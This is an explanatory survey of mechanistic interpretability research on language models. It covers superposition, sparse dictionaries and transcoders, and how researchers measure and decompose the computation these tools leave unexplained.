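# Unexplained computation and the long tail of mechanisms in large neural networks

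## What it means to explain a network's computation

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Its developers choose the data and write the training procedure, but not the rules the finished network uses to produce its next word. Training sets billions of numerical weights, which contain whatever rules there are. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover these rules by examining the numbers inside the network and working out which computations produce a given output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow. Explanations of large models leave out part of the computation, and anyone who wants to rely on such an explanation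 needs to know how much is missing and what it consists of.

### The forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network assigns each token a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treated this running total as a shared channel, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving aside some rescaling, the vector at any depth is a plain sum:

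residual stream = starting vector + all attention outputs so far + all multilayer perceptron outputs so far

Because it is a sum, researchers can ask how much each component put in.

Attention layers move information between tokens. For each token, an attention layer computes a score for that token and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes information from those tokens in those proportions. The layer therefore does two computations, one that determines where information comes from (the attention pattern) and another that determines what gets moved. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one token's vector at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length.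 The entries of the longer middle vector are the neurons.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run of the network is called a forward pass. Anyone who has the weights can print every number in it, but the numbers come with no explanation of what they represent.

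### Features, and why neurons are hard to read

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents internally. Plausible examples are "this text is in French" and "the next line should end in *rabbit*". Researchers also use the word for the internal pattern that represents the property. To avoid this confusion, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from philosophy and calls the property the content and the pattern its vehicle. Researchers usually work on the assumption that each vehicle is a direction in activation space, the space of possible values for the numbers at some point in the network. The more strongly the property is present, the further the vector of those numbers extends in that direction. This assumption holds well enough to be useful, though Barez and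 colleagues list counterexamples and call it an approximation.

Looking for features in single neurons mostly fails in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this are called polysemantic. The leading explanation for them is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

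A two-feature example from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, shows how this can work. Suppose the network has one number, h, to record two features: f₁ (the text is in French) and f₂ (the text mentions a dog). Each is either 0 or 1, each equals 1 with probability p, and they are independent. Let h = f₁ − f₂. To read f₁ back, take h if it is positive and 0 otherwise. To read f₂ back, do the same with −h. Both readings are right unless the text is French *and* mentions a dog, in which case the two features cancel and h is 0, just as it is when neither is present. If p is 1%, that happens once in ten thousand texts. The expected squared error over both features is 2p², or 0.0002, whereas a network that used h only for f₁ and always read f₂ as 0 would have an error of p, or 0.01. The nonlinear step is essential because a purely linear readout of h never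 recovers more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

The arrangement helps because the features are sparse, meaning rarely active. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions and saw the same effect. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two opposed pairs like the one above, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Large networks have far more room, because although a space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles, the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with n. The drawback is interference, which means that when one feature is active, others that overlap with it appear slightly active too.

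Whether large language models work this way is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Shi and colleagues point out that even when two neurons represent only two features, in orthogonal directions, both neurons will look polysemantic if those directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues give another example, with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which implies a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for either of two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. On any of these accounts, the neuron is the wrong unit of analysis, and researchers have had to construct better ones.

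### The tools

A sparse autoencoder, or sparse dictionary, is a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a direction that the dictionary has learned, and each f(x) says how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises the squared distance between x and the approximation, and it also penalises the total of the f values, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues applied dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 directions to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, developed the method independently. Each learned unit is a latent, and the average number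 of latents active on a token is the dictionary's L0. A latent is a unit of the dictionary, not of the network under study, and it may or may not match one of the network's features. Whatever the sum fails to rebuild, x minus its approximation, is the reconstruction error.

An autoencoder describes a state of the network but not how the network reached it. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that imitates a step of computation by predicting an MLP's output from its input. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer version, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting it for the MLPs gives a replacement model with more readable parts. For a given prompt, with the attention patterns held fixed, the direct effect of one latent on a later one is an activation times a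 weight, and these effects are additive. However, a transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs by a different method from the one the layer uses, and good reconstruction alone does not rule this out.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a given behaviour. It can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are attention heads, MLPs or latents and whose edges are flows of information. Definitions differ in strictness. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a minimal subgraph that executes a specific task, while *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) requires the subgraph to reproduce the model's input-output behaviour by itself. The circuits that Ameisen and colleagues trace do not meet this stricter standard, because they rely on error nodes to make the graphs add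 up to the real model's activations. These nodes carry the reconstruction error and feed into other nodes, but have no interpretation. A mechanism is a reusable piece of computation that maps some internal conditions to some effect, and a circuit may contain many mechanisms.

Ablation means removing or replacing a component's activity and seeing how the output changes. The simplest way is to set a neuron or latent to zero. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes two other interventions: replacing the computation of a group of units with a simpler function, and patching in an activation recorded on a different input. If the output changes, the component mattered on that input. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that the component didn't matter, because several mechanisms often push toward the same output in parallel, and removing one of them may then change very little.

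### What an explanation has to do

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making in practical terms, as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other goal such as controlling it. In practice, this means breaking the network into parts, describing what the parts do and how they interact, and then testing that description. Philosophers of science have long asked for explanations of this kind. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) takes its definition of a mechanism from the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen, for whom a mechanism performs its function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation.

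*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a well-known example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The traced graph contained a group of latents for Dallas that promoted a group for Texas, which combined with a "say a capital" group to promote "Austin". The researchers tested this account's predictions in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group, left the "say a capital" group largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the Texas group while activating latents for California produced "Sacramento". The two-step route was only part of the computation, since the graph also showed a shortcut alongside it.

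Much interpretability work stops well short of fully explaining a network's computation. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. The lowest requires only that some decoder can extract the feature from the activations, whether or not the network uses it. A higher level requires that the model behave as before when a reconstruction replaces the activations. The highest requires that the account predict the results of changes that were not used to construct it. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next, so "explained" can mean very different things in different papers.

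It is also hard to count a network's mechanisms. When a researcher trains a larger dictionary, one latent often splits into several narrower ones, and the method gives no way to tell which version is correct. Williams and colleagues argue that there may be no single true decomposition, just as there is no single correct level at which to describe an organism. That seems right, and it means that any count of mechanisms depends on the chosen level of detail. Any decomposition can still omit computation that changes the model's outputs.

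### Three measures of "unexplained"

Coverage is the share of a network's computation, by a stated measure, that has a tested explanation. Stating the measure matters because at least three different quantities are treated as the unexplained share.

The most common measure of what an explanation leaves out is the fraction of variance unexplained. Researchers record activations at some point in the network over many tokens, take the average squared length of the reconstruction error, and divide it by the variance of the activations. Ameisen and colleagues report a similar normalised error of about 22% for their largest transcoder on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The measure weights errors in every direction equally, whether or not later layers use that direction.

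Another measure covers a single output token on a single prompt. Researchers trace every path in the graph back from the output and calculate how much of the influence originates at error nodes and how much at input tokens. In one representative graph, for a smaller 18-layer model, error nodes accounted for about 39% of the total influence on the prediction, as measured in the graph. Attention patterns are held fixed in the graph, so neither the error nodes' share nor the total includes the computation that formed those patterns.

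The last measure is a judgement about whole prompts. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The team chose these prompts itself, and a prompt can count as a success even if most of the computation behind it remains unexamined. The researchers say that even in the successful cases, their discoveries capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

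No formula converts one of these quantities into another. For example, an activation might have two components, one that accounts for 99% of the variance but that later layers don't use, and one that accounts for 1% and determines the answer. A dictionary that reconstructs only the large component leaves just 1% of the variance unexplained but misses everything that influences the answer. A low share of error-node influence doesn't guarantee a satisfying account either. When a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and then reaches "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". The graph that Ameisen and colleagues obtained for this case links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to cover attention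 patterns. In other cases, Ameisen and colleagues found informative mechanisms despite the error nodes. The phrase "dark matter" adds to the confusion because researchers use it for several of these quantities. Ameisen and colleagues use it for the mechanisms that their transcoders leave unobserved.

### Noise, backlog or long tail

Is the leftover noise, a backlog that more work will clear, or a growing body of mechanisms that nobody will ever read?

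If the unexplained part is noise, an artefact of imperfect dictionaries that the model's behaviour does not depend on, then deleting the reconstruction error should change the output little. If it is a backlog, larger dictionaries and more hours of analysis should keep shrinking it. Ameisen and colleagues partly favour this second explanation. They attribute some of their dark matter to dictionaries too small to hold a latent for every concept the model might know, though they also found diminishing returns as the dictionaries grew. A third possibility is that each gain in capability brings new mechanisms, many of them narrow and rarely active, faster than people or machines can explain them. Coverage would then fall even while the number of explained mechanisms rose every year. A single percentage, taken from one model at one time, is compatible with all three explanations, and different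 ones may apply to different parts of what is unexplained.

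## How to measure what a sparse dictionary leaves out

Researchers have to measure what a sparse dictionary leaves out before they can say whether it is noise, a backlog or a long tail. They usually start with a single layer of one model, where they compare the dictionary's reconstruction with the original activations and run the model on the reconstruction to see how much worse it predicts text. These two measurements can disagree, and both depend on choices made beforehand.

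### Comparing the reconstruction with the activations

The first step is to choose a layer and a site within it, which can be the residual stream, the attention output or the MLP output. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025; first released by OpenAI in 2024) used the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They wanted a layer with many features that was not yet specialised for predicting the next token. The error can differ considerably between layers. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) measured it at every layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. It rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle, dipped, and then climbed sharply at the end.

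Next, the researcher runs text through the model and records the activations. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) used 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each and dropped the first 200 positions of each, leaving about 247,000 activations. Dictionaries reconstruct early tokens more easily, so keeping them would have made the error look smaller. A few unusually long vectors can also dominate an average of squares, so Zaher and colleagues trimmed the extremes.

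Researchers can train a new dictionary or use an existing one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained each dictionary on 500 million tokens, which took about twelve hours on one GPU. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides trained dictionaries for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, with about 16,000 to 1 million latents and target L0 values from 10 to 150.

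With x for an activation, x̂ for its reconstruction and x̄ for the average activation, the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, is

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that is no better than using the average every time. Many papers instead report explained variance, which is 1 − FVU. Normalisations differ slightly. For example, Zaher and colleagues divide each token's error by ‖x‖² without subtracting the average, so their values are not directly comparable with an FVU.

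### Choosing L0

An FVU means very little without an L0 because reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions, as Gao and colleagues point out. They also describe the opposite extreme, a dictionary so wide that it has a latent for practically every possible activation. Such a dictionary could reconstruct everything with one active latent per token, but it would explain nothing.

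A dictionary can explain most of the variance without giving a compact description. One dictionary in the *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, a set that an individual trained on a small Gemma 4 model, explains 97% of the variance, but it uses an average of 1,151 active latents for activations with only 1,536 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues explained less of the variance, 85%, at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, but their description was far more compact, with 160 active latents for 2,304 dimensions.

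L0 also affects which directions a dictionary learns. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions a and b of equal length, and usually appear together, so that the activation is a + b. A dictionary that may use only one latent per token does best with a blend of the two. The blend matches neither feature but reconstructs a + b exactly, whereas a latent for a alone leaves half the squared length unexplained. Too high an L0 also causes trouble, because it allows other, degenerate mixtures. In tests that Shi and colleagues describe on synthetic data, where the true features are known, different L0 values gave the most accurate directions and the most accurate activations. There may be no single correct setting, so a careful measurement covers several.

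### Running the model on the reconstruction

To find out whether later layers use the missing part, researchers replace x with its reconstruction x̂ at the chosen layer, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the model's cross-entropy loss with and without the replacement. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

rise in loss = loss with x̂ − loss with x

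Some papers also report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of output probabilities, which detects changes among the other tokens even when the correct token's probability stays the same. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses "reconstruction" for measures such as FVU and "replacement" for KL divergence and how often the two models agree on the most likely token.

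A rise in loss of, say, 0.2 is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers often convert it to a percentage:

loss recovered = (loss with x removed − loss with x̂) ÷ (loss with x removed − loss with x)

This percentage makes dictionaries look better than they are, because setting the whole residual stream to zero raises the loss so much that the denominator becomes huge. If the loss is normally 2, rises to 12 with the activation set to zero and is 2.5 after splicing, the dictionary has "recovered" 95% of the loss even though splicing it in made the model much worse. Some researchers use the average activation instead of zero, and Shi and colleagues warn that the two versions are not comparable.

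The percentage of loss recovered can barely differ between dictionaries trained on very different amounts of data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5 million tokens recovered 99.5% of the loss, and one trained on 500 million recovered 99.7%. Both had L0 values of 1,700 or more.

Gao and colleagues proposed a more informative unit, the training compute that a language model would need to reach the same loss. They trained their largest GPT-4 dictionary, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens. It recovered 98.2% of the loss by the zero-ablation formula, but with its reconstruction spliced in at one layer, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. This drop means that at least part of what the dictionary missed helped GPT-4 predict text and was not just noise.

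### Values from 2024 and after

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained dictionaries of three widths on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. Each left at most 35% of the variance unexplained. The widest had 34 million latents, but according to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million of them ever activated in a large sample of text. The other 65% or so were dead, compared with 7% in the 16-million-latent GPT-4 dictionary.

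Later dictionaries for smaller, open models leave less variance unexplained. Korznikov and colleagues explained 85% of the variance at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, an FVU of 0.15, and reached an FVU of 0.11 at layer 19. These figures are not evidence of steady progress since Claude 3 Sonnet, because the model, layer, width and L0 all differ.

Similar FVU can come with different rises in loss, which also complicates comparisons across sites and models. On Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues found roughly the same FVU at all three sites, but splicing consistently did more damage in the residual stream than at the attention or MLP outputs. That makes sense, since the residual stream carries everything the model has computed so far. The architecture matters too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports higher KL divergence for transcoders on Gemma 3 than for matched ones on Llama and Qwen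 models at similar L0, and connects this to an extra normalisation step that Gemma 3 applies after each MLP.

Scale may also distort the measure. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an individual's research log, describes a case in which explained variance rose with model size at fixed sparsity while the spliced models got worse. The proposed cause is that activation variance grows with scale, which enlarges the denominator of the FVU and makes the same error look smaller. The log covers only middle layers and a narrow range of settings, and its author says it is not a scaling law. Still, the effect is worth checking for when tracking FVU across generations of models.

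Although FVU is a bad way to compare a Gemma layer with a GPT-4 layer, it is still reasonable for comparing two widths of the same kind of dictionary. When Gao and colleagues held the model, layer and L0 fixed and varied only the width, the reconstruction error and the rise in loss tracked each other closely.

### Wider dictionaries and the constant term

If the leftover is a backlog, wider dictionaries should keep reducing it. Gao and colleagues found that the error fell as a power law in the number of latents, and that adding a constant to the formula substantially improved the fit:

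error = A × width^(−α) + B

Only the first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. In the joint fit for GPT-4, α and B both depend on the number of active latents. With 50 active latents, α is about 0.18 and B is about 0.19. Allowing more active latents makes α larger and B smaller.

Engels and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to published dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with L0 near 60:

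FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317)

The table gives values from this formula. For comparison, the last column shows an illustrative power law with no constant term, chosen to match the fit at 16,384 and 1,048,576 latents.

| Latents | Part that shrinks | FVU from the fit | FVU with no constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
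| about 1 billion | 0.004 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

Halving the part that shrinks takes a dictionary 2^(1/0.317), or about nine, times wider. Going from 1 million latents to 9 million would lower the FVU only from 0.22 to 0.20, because most of the 0.22 is the constant. With the GPT-4 exponent of 0.18, halving takes a dictionary about 46 times wider. The two fits come from different layers and kinds of dictionary, so model size may not be the only reason for the difference. But Gao and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within the GPT-4 family, and found that larger models needed more latents to reach the same error and that their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

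The fitted constant of 0.186 is an extrapolation. Nobody has trained a billion-latent dictionary on Gemma 2 9B, and the two curves in the table differ by only about 0.01 at the middle width, even though they predict very different results at very large widths. The constant therefore doesn't prove that no sparse dictionary could explain the remaining 18.6% of the variance, let alone that no method could.

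One possible source of a constant, suggested by Gao and colleagues, is something like unstructured noise in the activations, which a dictionary can hardly compress. In a control that Shi and colleagues describe, the error on purely random data fell with an exponent of about 0.04, compared with 0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small. A component that shrinks so slowly would look like a constant over any practical range of widths.

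Zaher and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. If activations lie on a curved surface, as they might when the model represents a quantity by position along a curve, a dictionary with few active latents approximates that surface with flat pieces, which don't fully capture its curvature. To test this, they built 150 artificial surfaces and varied their dimension and curvature independently. Dimension mostly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary widened, while curvature better predicted the error that remained at the largest width. Dictionaries reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly.

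The evidence from real models is more limited. Zaher and colleagues used 844 published dictionaries for Gemma 2, but only six layers had enough different widths to estimate a constant. Among those six, layers with more curvature had higher constants. However, the dictionaries also had different training budgets at different widths, which could have changed the shape of the scaling curves. Curvature alone doesn't imply a permanent floor either, since more latents can follow a curve more finely, and the researchers leave open whether there would still be a remainder at unlimited width. Even without a floor, a small exponent would be a serious obstacle. If halving the remainder takes a dictionary at least nine times as wide, it may never be practical to explain everything that is left, even if the amount is finite.

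### Why variance is a poor guide to importance

Training on squared error pushes a dictionary to assign latents wherever the activations vary most, whether or not the model uses that variation. Shi and colleagues describe a case that Braun and colleagues found in 2024. At one site, an ordinary dictionary used 593 latents for the direction with the highest variance, while a second dictionary, also trained to preserve the model's outputs, used two. Replacing the activation along that direction with values from other inputs had almost no effect on the model, except at the first token of the text. The ordinary dictionary had improved its FVU by describing in great detail a direction that hardly mattered to the model. Components with little variance can also have large effects.

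The rise in loss after splicing avoids this problem but needs a baseline, because any change to an activation may raise the loss. In 2024 Wes Gurnee compared replacing each activation with the dictionary's reconstruction and replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. According to Zaher and colleagues' summary, the reconstruction raised the loss more, and in some layers several times as much. Gurnee called the errors pathological. The worry was that dictionaries systematically missed what the model relied on, in which case a dictionary could have a small FVU and still leave out much of what matters to the model's output.

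Two replies the same year, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, changed the baseline. They moved each activation along the difference between two real activations instead of adding noise in a random direction. Engels and colleagues report that the gap then disappeared. This is plausibly because real activations vary along relatively few directions, so random noise mostly moves them in directions the model rarely uses, where it can tolerate changes.

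The replies seem right that "pathological" was too strong, but they don't show that the errors are harmless. If a reconstruction error does as much damage as a genuine activation change of the same size, the error lies along directions that affect the model's behavior, so it is unlikely to be mere noise.

### Controls with random directions

A low FVU and a small rise in loss don't show that the latents correspond to anything in the network. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by limiting what dictionaries could learn. In one version, they fixed every direction at random and trained only the other parameters. In another, they fixed the encoder, which computes how active each latent is. In a third, directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

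They scored the results on several tests. Probing uses the activity of one latent to detect a concept such as the sentiment of a text, and guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing swaps latents between, for instance, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checks that the model changes the country it names but not the other facts it gives. These are the scores for one type of dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with L0 at 160:

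| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions held near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The dictionary held near its random initialization scored 0.88 on interpretability, and the trained one scored 0.90. In this test, one language model describes each latent, and another uses the description to predict which texts activate that latent.

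The near-random result is less damning than it sounds because the directions still had plenty of room to learn. A direction with cosine 0.8 to its starting point can also have cosine 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Frozen directions did worse at causal editing and much worse at reconstruction, with an FVU of 0.43 against 0.15, even though the researchers had drawn them to match the overall spread of real activations. Shi and colleagues add that the encoder and thresholds were still trained in the frozen version, and that trained and frozen directions gave clearly different results in a separate test of how a small model works out which of two people receives something.

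The controls do discredit some of the tests. Probing barely distinguished frozen directions from trained ones, probably because a dictionary with more than 70,000 latents will contain one that correlates with almost any concept. The controls also show that explained variance can't be read as the share of a layer's computation that a dictionary explains, since random directions explained 57% of the variance here. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict on sparse dictionaries. Their experiments on artificial data support this reading. When they built activations from 3,200 known directions, all equally common, one standard type of dictionary explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the directions, while another type matched nearly all of them.

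Another check is to randomise the language model instead of the dictionary. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, dictionaries trained on models with random weights had reconstruction and interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. Tests with a known answer are better at telling the two apart. In a chess study that Shi and colleagues discuss, researchers tried to rebuild the board position from a dictionary's latents. The best dictionaries for the trained model scored 0.85, and those for a random model scored 0.01.

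Another useful check is to repeat the training from a different random start, since two runs should learn the same directions if those directions belong to the network. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* tracked agreement between runs in a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by the twentieth pass through the data, but agreement kept rising for more than a thousand passes. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes the same problem when compute is limited, where reconstruction appears to have converged but the directions from separate runs agree hardly better than random ones. A researcher who stops training once the FVU levels off may have a dictionary whose latents a second run would not reproduce.

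## What the reconstruction error is made of

The fraction of variance unexplained measures the size of the reconstruction error, but how to reduce the error depends on what it contains. A wider dictionary can capture features that a narrower one had no room for, but it may do little about structure that doesn't fit the form of a sparse sum, or about errors that the dictionary itself introduces. Engels and colleagues tried to separate these cases by measuring how much of the error they could predict from the activation.

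### Predicting the error from the activation

The experiments covered 329 published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each dictionary, the researchers fitted two linear regressions on 150,000 of their 247,000 or so activations and tested the regressions on the rest. With e(x) = x − x̂ for the reconstruction error, one regression predicted the whole error vector and the other predicted its squared length:

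e(x) ≈ Bx + c

‖e(x)‖² ≈ a·x + k

Here B is a matrix, a and c are vectors, and k is a number. The score is R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. For the error vector, R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, and it was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with more active latents. For the error's squared length, it ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 and was lowest in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors of the error's length, such as the token's identity, the activation's length or the model's loss, did much worse in all but the earliest layers.

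A small example shows why such predictions can work. Suppose an activation contains several features in perpendicular directions, and the dictionary has learned all but two of them, y₁ and y₂. The error is then the part of the activation that lies along y₁ and y₂, and a fixed matrix can extract that part from any activation. The error's squared length is also predictable if each feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength. With strengths of 2 and 3, the squared length is 0, 4, 9 or 13, depending on which features are present, and the dot product of the activation with 2y₁ + 3y₂ equals the squared length in each case. Real features overlap and vary in strength, which makes the predictions less accurate. Still, we would expect high scores if much of the error consists of ordinary features that the dictionary hasn't learned.

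Engels and colleagues also compared dictionaries of different widths at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They predicted a larger dictionary's squared error on each token by multiplying a smaller dictionary's error on that token by a single constant. The predictions were good, but got worse as the difference in width grew. Larger dictionaries therefore have less error, but mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly as small ones do.

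### Linear and nonlinear error

The regression on the error vector splits every activation into three parts:

x = x̂ + linear error + nonlinear error

linear error = Bx + c

nonlinear error = e(x) − (Bx + c)

The nonlinear FVU is the fraction of the activation's variance that remains unexplained after adding the linear error to the reconstruction. At the middle layers of both Gemma models, with L0 held fixed, the linear error shrank as dictionaries widened, but the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant. At other layers, the nonlinear FVU fell slightly. Engels and colleagues extrapolate this flat trend to larger dictionaries, which would mean that widening the dictionary alone can't remove the nonlinear error.

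The linear error can be predicted without being explained. If a dictionary always outputs zero, its error equals the activation, which a linear regression predicts perfectly, but we learn nothing about the network from this. The matrix B doesn't help much either. For Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, it contains about 5.3 million unlabeled numbers. The nonlinear error may still be interpretable. As Shi and colleagues point out, the split is relative to one kind of predictor, and the remainder can contain structure of any sort.

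They warn that the R² of 0.15 to 0.72 is an average over the coordinates of the error vector. Suppose the error has two coordinates, one with a variance of 99 that the regression can't predict at all and one with a variance of 1 that it predicts perfectly. The average R² is 0.5, but the regression predicts only 1% of the total variance. Engels and colleagues say in summary that about half of the error vector is linearly predictable, which should not be read as half of its variance.

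### Whether the two parts differ

To test whether the linear and nonlinear errors differ in content, Engels and colleagues chose a dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B whose two errors were about equally large, and trained a new dictionary on each. The dictionary trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear error left 59%. The researchers also used a language model to score the interpretability of 1,000 latents from each new dictionary, and latents from the linear error scored about five percentage points higher. Across the whole set of dictionaries, the squared length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from the activation than that of the linear error.

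These results all agree in direction, but the differences are small. The linear and nonlinear errors are probably each a mixture of missing features and something else. If the linear error consisted almost entirely of missing features and the nonlinear error of something else, we would expect a bigger difference than 54% versus 59%.

Adding either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction before running the remaining layers lowered the model's loss roughly in proportion to the size of the error added. The linear error may have helped slightly more than its size would predict. Later layers evidently use the nonlinear error too, so it isn't just noise.

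Experiments on particular tasks also show that models depend on what dictionaries miss. According to Shi and colleagues, Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual-stream errors from a circuit made it perform far worse, while removing the errors at attention and MLP outputs did less damage. In 2025 other researchers applied the same method to Gemma 2 2B, using sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", after which the verb must be plural. They replaced the residual-stream errors at the last word with their averages in all but the final two layers. Performance fell to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is the intact model. Restoring a few dozen latents around layers 18 and 19 to their original values brought it back to about 0.8. The errors in earlier layers therefore seem to contribute largely through latents that the later dictionaries contain. These errors might be partial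 versions of those features, which the model builds up over several layers, or separate features that the dictionaries missed. The experiment can't distinguish between the two.

Engels and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the nonlinear error. First, they tested whether the dictionary had learned suitable directions but its encoder, which computes all the latents in a single step, selected poorly among them. They replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search that adds directions one by one until it reaches the same number of active latents. The total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear FVU hardly changed, so poor selection by the encoder is not the main source of the nonlinear error.

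The other attempt used dictionaries for the components that feed into the layer, namely the previous residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. Their reconstructions predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. The layer's own reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this is partly an artefact, because the nonlinear error is by definition x minus that reconstruction minus the linear error.

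### Dense structure and errors that the dictionary adds

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense component, which no small set of directions can represent. A dictionary that has learned the most common features then leaves

e(x) = features not yet learned + dense structure + errors that the dictionary introduces

On this account, the linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and dense structure, and the nonlinear error mostly of errors the dictionary introduces. The researchers tested the idea on artificial activations whose composition they knew. They treated a dictionary's reconstructions as the model's activations, deleted some latents to imitate unlearned features, and added noise either to the activations or to the dictionary's output. Their estimates of the dense and introduced parts correlated with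 the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. However, when they built activations from random directions, the method failed even without noise. It seems to work only if the network's features are arranged much like a dictionary's latents, which is hard to check.

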